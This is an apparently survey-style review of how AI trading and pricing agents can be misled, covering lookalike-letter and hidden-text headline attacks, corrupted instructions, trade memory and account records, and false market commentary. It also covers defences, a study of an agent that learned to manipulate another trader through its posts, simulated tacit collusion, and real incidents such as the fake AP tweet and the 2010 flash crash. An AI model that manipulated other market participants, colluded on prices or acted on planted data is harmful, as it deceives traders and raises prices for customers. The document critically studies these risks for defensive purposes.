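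Their system traded ten large American stocks with $1 million from February 2024 to April 2025. It combined a price forecast with a score from FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, for how positive each headline was. With true headlines, it earned 19.2% over the 14 months, compared with 7.9% using the price forecast alone. The researchers then altered one stock's headlines on one day, let the system trade normally for the rest of the period, and repeated this for every stock and day with news.

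| | Lookalike letters | Hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines misread | 99.1% | 65.6% |
| Average change in final return | −3.67 points | −3.18 points |
| Largest loss | −17.7 points | −17.7 points |

The worst of thousands of results would have wiped out almost all of the profit. That figure covers the full 14 months, although the paper calls it a fall in annual returns. Both attacks had this result when applied to Tesla on February 28, 2024, which suggests that one changed trade near the start affected many later ones. An attacker could not have known on which day an attack would do the most damage. Altering Nvidia's headlines with lookalike letters a day later would have raised the final return by 4.58 points.

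OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was the hardest to mislead. The lookalike letters changed its final return by an average of 0.5 percentage points in either direction, compared with 4.5 for FinBERT. On true headlines, the system earned 16.8% with o3, less than with FinBERT. But one attack with lookalike letters would, on average, cut FinBERT's return to about 15.5%.

A simple program that changed the Cyrillic letters back stopped every letter-swapping attack in the researchers' tests, but attackers could switch to other lookalike characters. Some news-collection software already removes certain kinds of hidden text, while other software does not. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that news suppliers keep the original code of each headline and a copy of what a reader would see. Comparing the two would expose hidden text but would not detect a false claim written in ordinary text.

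An attacker can also make small visible changes to real news, such as altering a number or reversing the direction of a trend. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program that rewrote news this way and learned from the changes that worked. It changed 26.67% of an agent's decisions in a test on bitcoin data. False items made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved, which would be a high share for an attacker to achieve on a real feed. The program also altered the agent's instructions to make it overconfident or afraid of losses, so the false news did not cause the whole effect. According to the paper, giving the agent an analysis of past prices made it harder to mislead.

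### Corrupted instructions, memory and account records

The attacks described so far mostly affect what an agent reads about the world, but an attacker with access to the agent's own system could also change what it reads about itself. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two types of agent. An adaptive agent chose which tools to use and when, while a rule-following agent always went through the same steps of analysis, decision and trade. Each started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large American companies at historical prices for October. The table shows their returns.

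| What the researchers corrupted | Adaptive: true data | Adaptive: corrupted | Rule-following: true data | Rule-following: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% | 5.26% | Not reported | 5.83% |
| Instructions | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
| Stored record of past trades | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

False news more than halved the adaptive agent's return. The paper concludes that the rule-following agent was more robust, because it earned 5.83% with false news and kept its holdings well spread. But the paper does not report that agent's return with true news. In the other experiments the agent earned less than 1% on true data, so the 5.83% return is not evidence of whether the false news did any harm.

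The researchers call their attack on the instructions prompt injection, but they edited the agents' instructions directly. Wang and Saxena added commands to the news, where they competed with the agents' intact instructions. The low success rate in their test therefore does not contradict the large fall in the adaptive agent's return in this experiment. With the edited instructions, the adaptive agent made 391 trades in the month instead of 47.

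False records of current holdings did the most damage. Each time the rule-following agent checked its account, the records still listed shares it had already sold, so it sold more. Because it could sell borrowed shares, it built up a large bet against a rising market. Its positions averaged more than six times the value of its portfolio, which a real broker's borrowing limits would normally prevent.

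The adaptive agent had the opposite problem. Its records always showed that it owned none of a particular stock, so it kept buying. The stock rose, and the agent earned more than it had with true records. An owner who looked only at the profit would have seen no reason to investigate. Comparing the agent's records with the broker's statement each day would reveal both errors, unless the attacker had also altered the statement.

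In another test, Yan and colleagues took over the tools that supplied the adaptive agent with prices and social media posts. The false prices showed Apple and Microsoft down by about 60%, and the agent bought both. The next day the prices returned to near their true level, and the agent sold everything to collect what looked like a large gain. On the third day, it acted as if it still owned the Apple shares. Comparing the prices with the posts would not have exposed the deception, because the researchers controlled both.

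The size of these effects is uncertain because the paper gives only one result for each condition, from a single month without trading costs. Small differences, such as 0.91% against 0.57%, could easily be chance. The 61% loss is harder to dismiss as chance because the researchers traced how the false record caused it.

### An agent that learns to mislead others

In these experiments, people wrote the false information or designed a program to produce it. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) instead studied an agent that learned to mislead another trader without anyone telling it to. At each step, the agent chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative its next social media post should be. A language model then wrote the post. A second trading program read the posts and bought or sold according to their tone.

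The agent's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what its two choices meant. It learned by trial and error to set the tone of its posts in a way that raised its profit. Across eight stocks and one fund, its average daily profit rose 50%, from about $533 without posts to about $803 with them.

The second trader's average loss grew by only about $2 a day, from $17 to $20 after rounding. So most of the agent's extra $270 must have come from elsewhere, presumably trades against the historical orders that Byrd replayed in the simulation. The people who placed those orders could not react to the posts or to the agent's trades.

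The evidence for the 50% increase is also thin. For seven of the nine securities, the agent's daily profit without posts had a standard deviation of more than $1,500, and the paper reports no test of whether chance could explain the increase. The profits also come from the same market data that the agent was trained on. In a separate test without posts, the agent earned more than $500 a day on its training data but only about $20 on new data. The experiment shows how an agent could come to manipulate others without being instructed to, but it is weak evidence that doing so would be profitable in practice.

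### From changed decisions to market prices

None of these experiments measures a market crash, despite the title of Wang and Saxena's paper. Their success rate measures how often the agent's decisions changed, and the prices in their replay came from historical records that the agent's trades could not affect. The same is true of the experiments by Rizvani and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues. In Byrd's simulation, the agents' orders entered an order book and could affect the price, but the paper reports profits, not price changes.

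Wang and Saxena found that each piece of false good news led an agent with $20,000 to spend about $16,000. They estimate that an order of this size would move the price against the agent, costing it between $5 and $20 even in a thinly traded stock. They argue that the effect could become large if many agents read the same post and traded at once, but they do not establish how many agents that would take. Robinhood, an American broker, began letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts in 2026.

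An attack can also have a high success rate but little effect on orders. Suppose 1,000 of these agents follow the same stock. None of them owns it, 200 are about to buy, and the other 800 plan to do nothing. A false report of an arrest changes every decision to "sell". The success rate is 100%, but nobody has any shares to sell, so the only effect is that 200 agents cancel purchases of $16,000 each, or $3.2 million in total. A false takeover rumour that led the other 800 agents to buy $16,000 of shares each would have a success rate of only 80%, because the 200 buyers' decisions wouldn't change, but it would add $12.8 million of demand. That could move the price of a thinly traded stock a long way, though it would hardly matter for a company like Apple.

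Historical prices also leave out traders who know the takeover rumour is false and could push the price back, as they can when false orders move it. But if enough agents bought first, every agent that checks news against the market would see the price rising, and the rumour would look true.

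## Simulated markets: how one agent's error reaches other agents and the price

In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) simulated a market in which a misled agent's mistakes can move prices and affect other agents. Two or three firms sell similar products, and a language model sets each firm's price after seeing what every firm charged in the last five rounds. Lee and Park changed one firm's market data and ran the simulation for 300 rounds.

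### One gloomy sentence

The attacker in this study is a competitor with some control over the victim's data, perhaps through a company that supplies prices and commentary. It can change number formats (147 cents instead of 1.47), list the firms in a different order, or add a sentence of commentary, but it cannot give the victim's agent instructions or change the market itself. Adding a sentence about a stagnant market and weakening demand did the most damage.

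Demand was not weakening. It followed a fixed formula, which every agent received along with its parameters:

qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [1 + Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ)]

Here qᵢ is firm i's share of potential customers, pᵢ is its price and aᵢ is the quality of its product. The number μ describes how different the products are, and when it is low, a small price difference makes many customers switch. The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. In the experiments, aᵢ is 2, μ is 0.25 and each unit costs $1.00 to make.

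If two firms both charge $1.47, each serves about 47% of potential customers and earns about 22 cents per potential customer. If one of them cuts its price to $1.37, its share rises to 57% but its profit falls to 21 cents. Raising its price would also lower its profit, so $1.47 is the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn 34 cents per potential customer from each firm.

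Lee and Park summarise each market with an index based on the firms' average profit π in the last 50 rounds:

Δ = (π − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit) = (π − 0.223) / 0.115

The index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. If both firms sell at cost, it is −1.95. Anything lower means at least one firm is selling at a loss.

The table shows the average index over five runs of the two-firm market, with and without the gloomy sentence. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The last two columns are calculated from Lee and Park's parameters, assuming both firms charge the same price.

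| Model | Index without attack | Index with attack | Drop | Price without attack | Price with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 3.69 | $1.43 | $0.57 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | 2.76 | $1.18 | $0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | 2.70 | $1.20 | $0.58 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | 0.72 | $1.05 | $0.88 |
| Qwen-14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | 1.39 | $1.34 | $1.01 |
| Gemma-27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | 0.04 | $1.02 | $1.01 |
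| Qwen-32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | 0.45 | $1.12 | $1.01 |
| Llama-70B | 0.05 | −1.83 | 1.88 | $1.49 | $1.03 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | 0.35 | $1.08 | $1.00 |

For Gemma-9B, an index of −3.84 means that each firm lost about 22 cents per potential customer. At such low prices almost everyone buys, and each firm serves half the buyers, so each loses about 43 cents per sale. Both firms would be charging about $0.57, close to the simulation's lower limit of $0.50.

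Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. As the Qwen models get larger, for example, the drop rises from 0.72 to 1.39 and then falls to 0.35. But the drop also depends on the market's starting price. It was very small for Gemma-27B because its firms were already selling close to cost.

With the attack, prices differed more clearly by model size. All five of the larger models ended with prices just above cost, giving up nearly all their profit, while all four of the small ones ended below cost and sold at a loss.

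The sentence also lowered the index for three commercial models. The index fell by 2.54 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.49 for GPT-4o, which brought both to about cost, and by 1.13 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, to −0.41. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The effect of the gloomy sentence is too large to be an accident. In the data of three small models, it lowered the index by between 1.1 and 4.3 more than neutral sentences in the same place did.

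The results for number formats and the order of firms are less reliable. Llama-8B's index without an attack was −1.19 in the main experiment and 0.79 in the control experiment, although the settings were the same. That gap of almost 2 is larger than the average rise of 1.28 that followed changes to number formats. One of the reordering tests left Qwen-7B's firms in their usual order, but the index was still 0.30 higher, a statistically significant difference.

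### Why the other firm followed

Only one firm's agent read the gloomy sentence. The other firm's agent received true data, yet its price moved 83% to 99% as much as the first firm's, depending on the model. With three firms, the prices of the other two each moved 65% to 99% as much.

Some of this is sensible, because a firm loses customers when a rival undercuts it. The most profitable price in any single round is

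pᵢ = cost + μ / (1 − qᵢ)

Near the competitive price, this means cutting the price by about 42 cents for every dollar the rival cuts. Because a firm's share of customers cannot fall below zero, the formula never gives a price below $1.25, however little the rival charges. A firm that followed Gemma-9B below cost was therefore also making a mistake. It may have taken the misled agent's price as a sign of the price the market would support.

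Lee and Park also ran markets in which every firm calculates its price by rule. The commentary had no effect in those markets because the firms do not read it. They did not pair a misled language model with a rule-based rival, a test that would show how much of the error's spread depends on both firms using language models.

The index alone does not prove that both prices fell. If the misled firm charged $0.50 and the other charged $1.26, the misled firm would serve 95% of customers at a loss and the index would be −3.97. The measured price changes make equal prices the better assumption.

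They also mean that the attacker loses money, because the attacker is the other firm in the two-firm market. Customers gain, at least while both firms stay in business. An attacker would need another source of profit, such as a contract that pays out when the price falls, or enough money to outlast the victim, and the simulation includes neither.

### Cleaning the data and limiting the price

One defence is a program that cleans the data before the agent reads them. It deletes market commentary and converts some number formats back to the standard one. In the tests, it removed all the commentary attacks, and Gemma-9B's index rose from −3.84 to 0.36. However, the program finds commentary by its label, which every attack sentence carried. It doesn't check whether a sentence is misleading, so an attacker might get past it by putting the sentence outside the labelled commentary.

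Deleting commentary does no harm in this market, because the agents already know the demand formula. In a real market, commentary can be true and useful. Suppose a power plant's bidding agent reads recent prices and market notices, and a large plant nearby fails one morning. The failure appears in a notice but not yet in recent prices. If the program deletes the notice, the agent will make its usual offer, although power is about to become scarce.

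Lee and Park prove in general that no agent can tell two situations apart after cleaning if they differ only in their commentary. An agent could keep the true notices by checking where each one came from, as with the false news reports described earlier.

The other defence limits the price by instructing the misled agent to charge at least its cost, stay between $1.00 and $2.50, and change its price by no more than 15% per round, then correcting any price that breaks these rules. Under these limits, the four small models given the gloomy sentence had an index between −1.70 and −1.89, or prices of about $1.01 to $1.06 if both firms charged the same. The limits prevented the large losses, but the price still ended more than 40 cents below the competitive level. The 15% rule only slowed the fall, because a price of $1.47 can reach $1.00 in three rounds.

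The limits also changed prices when there was no attack. Qwen-7B's index rose from −1.52 to 0.84, a price increase from about $1.10 to $1.76. The middle of the permitted range is $1.75, so the agent may have treated the range as a hint about what to charge. If so, a rule meant to protect the firm would have cost its customers an extra 66 cents per unit. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the limits made the attack more damaging, lowering the index from −0.41 to −1.09.

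The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of four of the models, and it separated attacked runs from normal ones perfectly. But they tested it on the same sentences they used to train it. It can recognise sentences it has seen, but it might react just as strongly to honest bad news.

### High prices without an attacker

Even with true data, the firms that used GPT-4o had an index of 0.61. If they charged the same price, that index corresponds to a price of about $1.66, which is 19 cents above the competitive level. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating.

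Tacit collusion can keep prices high without any agreement or communication. Suppose two power plants can each serve all 100 MW of demand at a cost of $20 per MWh. If both offer power at $50, they share the demand and each earns a profit of $1,500 an hour. If one offers at $49 instead, it takes all the demand and earns $2,900 in the first hour. But if the other plant responds and both sell at $25 for the next four hours, each earns only $250 an hour. The plant that undercut has then made $3,900 in five hours instead of $7,500, so an agent that learns from experience may stop undercutting.

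In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tested whether bidding agents learn to behave like this. They simulated a grid with seven nodes and four competing plants. Over 100,000 rounds, each plant's agent learned by trial and error how far to raise its offers above cost. Each agent could see its own results and the price at every node, but not the other plants' offers.

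The researchers tried 18 versions with different demand, costs and line limits. The plants could produce 157 MW in total and demand never exceeded 96 MW, so without line limits no single plant was needed to meet demand, and prices were only modestly above the competitive level. Prices were much higher with line limits.

High prices on a congested grid can arise without collusion, because a full line can leave some customers dependent on one or two plants, which can then charge more whatever other plants do. To separate this market power from collusion, the researchers chose three suspicious versions and tested them in several ways.

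The researchers forced one plant to pursue immediate profit and watched the others. In two of the versions, at least two of the other plants cut their offers, which reduced the first plant's profit, then gradually raised them again. The researchers next retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profit. Offers did not fall consistently, but this punishment disappeared. Finally, they let the plants take turns choosing their most profitable offer. In the same two versions, the plants gained at first but later generally earned less than before.

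The third version also had high prices but showed none of these signs, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute its prices to market power. Even in the two versions that were consistent with collusion, the high offers after retraining suggest that market power was part of the cause. Price levels alone could not have distinguished collusion from market power.

These results show that collusion is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it would be. The researchers picked the cases that looked most suspicious, and they adapted their grid from one designed to allow strong collusion. During training, the software that evaluated each agent's choices could also use information from the whole market, which real competitors would not share.

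The forced change in one plant's offers also suggests how an error could spread. The other agents receive only prices and their own results, which don't show whether a plant undercut them to raise its own profit or because someone had corrupted its data. In two of the three versions, one misled agent might therefore cause others to cut their offers for a while. The researchers did not test this with corrupted data.

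### Traders who hold back

Collusion takes a different form among traders. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated speculators who have private information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how to trade on it.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and several speculators learn that it is worth $104. If they all buy heavily, the price soon gets close to $104 and leaves them little profit. If they all buy cautiously, the price might stop at $102, and they gain at least $2 on every share. The price is then wrong because it moved too little, even though no data are false and nobody placed a misleading order.

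Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two ways in which the simulated speculators came to trade cautiously. In one, when there was little random trading, an unusual price move showed that someone had traded too aggressively, and the others responded by trading aggressively themselves. The threat of this response kept everyone cautious.

When random trading was heavy, the speculators could not police one another like this, but they still became too cautious. An aggressive trade that lost money through bad luck received a low score, so the algorithm rarely retried it to check whether the loss was typical. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". With a moderate amount of random trading, neither mechanism worked well and the collusion largely disappeared.

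Goldstein argues that these results should carry over to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, do not know when they are in an experiment. Even so, the simulated market is much simpler than a real one, and an algorithm that trains against different opponents may learn different strategies.

### Why collusion can hide manipulation

Collusion makes manipulation harder to recognise because prices may not have been competitive before the attack. Suppose the competitive price at a node is $20, colluding agents have raised the price to $30, and false meter readings then raise it to $50. An investigator who compares the $50 with the price before the attack would find a distortion of $20 and miss the $10 caused by collusion. One who compares it with the plants' costs would find the full $30 but might blame all of it on the false readings.

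An attack could even make a market look more competitive. If false commentary lowered the price in the GPT-4o market from $1.66 to $1.47, the price would equal the competitive level. It would not count as distorted under the definition used here, even though one agent was acting on false information.

### When individual errors cancel

Errors in opposite directions also cancel among large numbers of agents, as long as the agents make them independently. If each of n agents has a typical error of σ and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the typical error in their total is

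σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

In the two-node grid, suppose 100 buyers at node 2 each need 1 MW and the line from the $20 plant can carry 103 MW. Each buyer's agent forecasts the buyer's demand with a typical error of 5% and bids for the forecast amount. If the bids total more than 103 MW, the day-ahead price at node 2 rises from $20 to $50. The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between agents' errors | Typical error in total demand | Chance that the price rises to $50 |
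|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 MW | Almost zero |
| 0.1 | 1.7 MW | 3% |
| 1 | 5 MW | 27% |

Each agent is equally accurate in all three rows. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice when comparing two agents, but among 100 agents it more than triples the error in total demand.

Agents make correlated errors when they rely on the same weather forecast, news feed or model. Competitors that buy bidding software from one supplier would also share that software's weaknesses. An attacker who corrupts a shared source also chooses the direction of the error, which is the case in the bottom row of the table.

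Language models may make similar errors even when they read different data, because they have learned from similar text. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI traders expected recent price changes to continue, much as human investors do, which helped produce bubbles. The AI traders also acted on their expectations more consistently than people do. Human retail investors often don't trade on what they say they believe, which may keep some of their shared errors out of the market. Instructions that corrected the AI traders' tendency to extrapolate from recent price changes made the bubbles significantly smaller.

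If many agents read the same false post and buy at once, their shared error can also look like a conspiracy. Their buying raises the trading volume and the average price. If they use limit orders, which trade only at a set price or better, they can also create a false impression of demand in the order book. Wang and Saxena point out that existing rules already treat several of these patterns as manipulation, though in this case only whoever wrote the post would have intended it.

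### When agents follow the price

Errors that start out independent can also become linked, because the agents all watch the same price. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models a market with two kinds of trader. Followers buy after a rise and sell after a fall, and contrarians do the opposite. The price change in each period is

β × (direction of the last change) + news

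where the direction is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall, and β is proportional to the number of followers minus the number of contrarians. If the two groups are the same size, β is zero and their trades cancel, so a run of falling prices lasts two periods on average. If followers outnumber contrarians and β is as large as the typical effect of news, a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods. If contrarians dominate to the same extent, it lasts 1.2.

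In Aldridge's model, betting against the followers is never profitable, even when they have pushed a price too far, because their next trades tend to move it further in the same direction. Traders who want a profit either join the followers or stay out.

Whether traders follow a trend or stop trading can depend on how many others are already following it. In one simulation, traders learned from experience whether to follow the trend. When 15% of them followed it at the start, almost all eventually stopped trading, but when 40% did, almost all came to follow it and the average run of price falls lengthened from 2.6 periods to 3.6.

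This result depends on the model having no true value for the price to return to. Traders who knew that value, or who could sell the same asset elsewhere at its proper price, would push the price back. So errors are more likely to build up when nobody in the market has a reliable outside source for the asset's value.

Market makers can also steady the price, because they earn a fee for taking the other side of trades. But they start to lose money when too many traders follow the trend. In one of Aldridge's examples, they all leave at once when the capital of the profit-seeking followers passes a certain level, and return only after that capital has fallen by almost 60%.

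Some agents can do better by starting a trend than by following one. Darius and colleagues imagined agents that make small purchases to attract followers and then sell to them at a higher price. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied a related strategy in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Their speculators are informed algorithms that consider how a trade now will affect later prices.

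Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102. The speculators buy together and push the price to $104. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which takes the price to $106. The speculators sell to them at that point. When the price falls back to $102, a follower who paid $106 has lost $4. According to Goldstein, the simulated speculators learned to coordinate such a pattern without communicating. Simpler algorithms that only reacted to past results behaved differently.

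Checking the data feed would not protect the followers, because every price they see is real. The market also contains traders who could bet on the price returning to its true value, but the model limits how much they can trade. With more capital, they might stop the bubble early.

Testing agents one at a time can miss how one agent's error reaches other agents and the price. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained a manipulator, a cautious arbitrageur and a trend-follower on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Periods of heavy losses were most frequent but shortest for the trend-follower, and least frequent but longest for the manipulator.

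However, each agent traded alone and its trades did not affect the price, so the manipulator, an agent rewarded for trading often, could not manipulate anything. The results also come from a single training run of each type, and two of the arbitrageurs learned to hold nothing.

According to Aldridge's later paper, the trend-follower's losses were so short because the agent sells half of its maximum holding after each fall, so it holds nothing after two periods. In a market where trades affect prices, that selling would prolong the fall for everyone else. An agent can therefore look harmless in a test of its own losses and still make a market less stable.

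Ordinary measures of market risk can miss the problem too. In Aldridge's model, a market of followers and an equally large market of contrarians have the same volatility, the same number of large falls and the same trading volume. The order of their price changes differs, so a regulator could tell the two markets apart by counting how often a rise follows a rise and a fall follows a fall. If β is a tenth of the typical effect of news, about 2,700 price changes, or less than four months of hourly prices, are enough to do this with at most a 5% chance of error.

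In the cryptocurrency data, from March 2024 to February 2026, hourly price changes showed no significant tendency to continue or reverse. Large falls clustered, but Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to volatile hours following one another, a pattern the model leaves out. Any effect of trend-following agents on these markets was either too small to appear in hourly prices or offset by other traders.

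## What has happened in real markets

Selling that triggers more selling, as in Aldridge's model, has happened in real markets. On April 23, 2013, hackers broke into the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injured president. The message set off this kind of selling, and American share prices dropped at once before recovering a few minutes later.

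### A hoax from a trusted account

The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, stood at about 1,578 when the fake AP tweet appeared at 1:07 p.m. Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013) reported in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans* that the index fell to 1,563 by 1:10, a drop of just under 1%, and recovered within three minutes as AP disowned the tweet. Trading continued because an automatic pause in a single stock generally required a fall of 10% in five minutes.

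The fall temporarily took $136 billion off the value of the companies in the index. Investors who held their shares throughout lost nothing, but someone who had $10,000 of shares before the fall, sold them at the bottom and bought them back after the recovery lost about $95, which went to whoever had bought the shares.

Reports from the time disagree about whether a program or a person sold first. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) attributes the first sales to a program that searched news sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". Fortune's *Tweet retreat did high frequency reading crash the market* (2013) cites Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who found that high-frequency traders first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, although most of their programs respond within milliseconds. He concluded that people probably made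 the first trades and that programs began selling once prices were falling.

The 15-second delay is reasonable evidence that the fastest firms were not responsible, but it is not evidence against programs in general. Programmers and traders told Rogow that a fairly small firm could have been responsible, and a small firm's program might well be that slow. Two weeks after the hoax, regulators had still not identified the firm.

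Whoever started the fall, most of the programs that worsened it did not need to read the tweet. Hunsader estimated that a fifth of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds. One trader at the New York Stock Exchange thought that programs had cancelled their buy orders, so each sale went through at a lower price. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, may have added to the selling.

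A check against a second source would have exposed the hoax. According to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, the message never appeared on AP's own news wire, which other news organisations rely on. A program that waited for the wire would have avoided the mistake. The exchange trader phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House and could see that nothing had happened.

The attackers may not have been seeking a trading profit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer hacking conspiracy charges unsealed against members syrian electronic army* attributes the false White House report to a group that claimed to act in support of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. An investigator who looked only for traders with suspicious gains could miss such an attacker.

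### Spoofing and the flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American stock markets fell sharply without any news to explain it. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen minutes. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, went from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was spoofing that day in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, charged him five years later. According to the CFTC (2015), he had modified ordinary trading software to keep four to six very large sell orders in the order book, at least three or four price levels above the best offer. The software moved the orders whenever the price moved, so other traders could see them but seldom trade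 against them.

Sarao later accepted a court order and admitted its findings. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his layered orders that day were worth $170 million to just over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the book. His software changed them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

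Another large seller, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed, had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. The program set its pace by trading volume, without regard to price, so it kept selling as the market fell. The table gives the order of events in New York time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The mutual fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:40 p.m. | Sarao cancels his layered orders |
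| About 2:42 p.m. | The steep fall in the E-mini begins |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds, after a fall of nearly 5% |
| 2:55 p.m. | The E-mini is back at its earlier price |

Sarao's layered orders were gone before the steep fall began, so they could not have pushed the price down during it. The CFTC instead argues that his orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which contributed to a sudden shortage of buyers, which in turn contributed to the crash.

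Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the first part of that argument with the full record of orders, timed to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders piled up in the hour before the crash, but only far from the best price, where Sarao placed his. Across several days of trading, they found that imbalances that far out had almost no power to predict later price changes. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and that the mutual fund company's selling in an already nervous market is enough to explain it.

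Experts for the government reached the opposite conclusion about distant orders. Fabre and Challet's later work on bitcoin gives some support to Aldrich and colleagues, since the predicted effect of large orders was greatest near the best price. Sarao's admission is good evidence of what he did and intended, but it does not settle the question, because he had no special knowledge of why other traders stopped buying.

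Even so, Aldrich and colleagues could not rule out that some trading programs read the distant part of the order book and drove other traders away by reacting to it. If many AI agents learned to use distant orders as a signal, the same orders could have a larger effect today than in 2010.

Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the data that traders were receiving. Starting at about the time of the crash, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices immediately began to recover. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust their data, or the rush of trading may have slowed the reports. The researchers call this finding preliminary. If the first explanation is right, delayed data helped to cause the largest crash of its kind, even though nobody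 had falsified the data.

The court ordered Sarao to pay about $38.6 million and banned him from trading for life. He also pleaded guilty to criminal charges of spoofing and wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to one year of home detention after spending four months in jail. The government had asked for leniency because he had helped it find other market cheats.

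### A program that lost track of its trades

In the *TradeTrap* experiment, an agent kept selling shares because false records showed that it still owned them. Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, made a similar mistake with real money on August 1, 2012, without an attacker's involvement.

Knight had left an old, unused function in the software that sent its orders to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC, a faulty update activated that function. The software then no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders, it made more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

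By the time Knight Capital stopped the errant trading, it had bought about $3.5 billion more than it sold in 80 stocks and sold about $3.15 billion more than it bought in 74 others, according to the SEC. It eventually lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the positions' combined value. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* (2013) reported disrupted prices in more than 140 stocks.

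The two sets of positions nearly cancelled each other out. A risk manager who checked only Knight's net exposure to the stock market would have seen about $350 million, a small part of the $6.65 billion in positions it held.

The experiments cannot measure how a misled agent would affect prices, because the agent trades at historical prices that it cannot change. Knight's loss provides evidence from a real market, where one firm's wrong record of its own trades was enough to move prices in more than a hundred stocks. An attacker who could corrupt such a record might cause the same damage, but would need access to the firm's systems. The victim would also have a strong reason to look for the cause, since it would bear much of the loss.

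### Electricity cases without a break-in

The electricity studies assume an attacker who rewrites meter readings. In FERC's cases from 2013, the meters worked properly, but companies misled an operator or took advantage of its rules.

In New England, the operator paid large customers to use less power from the grid. It measured each customer's reduction against a baseline, an estimate of how much power the customer would normally buy. FERC accused two paper mills in Maine of inflating their baselines. Both mills had their own generators and normally bought only part of their power.

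Suppose a mill uses 50 MW, of which it normally generates 40 MW and buys 10 MW. While the operator is measuring the baseline, the mill turns its generator down and buys 40 MW. It then returns to its normal 10 MW and claims payment for a 30 MW reduction, which earns it $1,800 an hour at $60 per MWh.

One of the mills, Rumford Paper, settled with FERC for a $10 million penalty and repaid about $2.8 million. The other, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, disputed the accusation.

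The meters in this scheme are accurate, so neither a bad-data test nor authentication would detect it. The operator wrongly concludes that the mill normally buys 40 MW, and would need to know about the generator to find the deception. An AI forecaster that learned each customer's habits from past meter readings could be deceived in the same way if the customer knew when it was learning. FERC objected to the payments, and the cases do not establish that the wholesale price moved.

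JP Morgan paid $410 million in 2013 to settle FERC's claims about the bank's electricity trading in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. The bank controlled power plants that were usually too expensive for the grid operators to use. FERC said the bank designed its offers so that the operators would pay those plants extra, outside the normal market price. The bank admitted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

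A simplified example shows how an offer can do this. A plant must produce at least 100 MW when it is on, at a real cost of $60 per MWh, and the market price is $35. The operator leaves the plant off if the owner offers its power at $60, but switches it on and pays the owner $3,500 an hour if the offer is $10. Operators also top up the income of plants they switch on, so that owners don't lose money by running them. If the rules let this owner claim costs of $90 per MWh, the top-up is $5,500 an hour. The owner then receives $9,000 an hour and spends $6,000.

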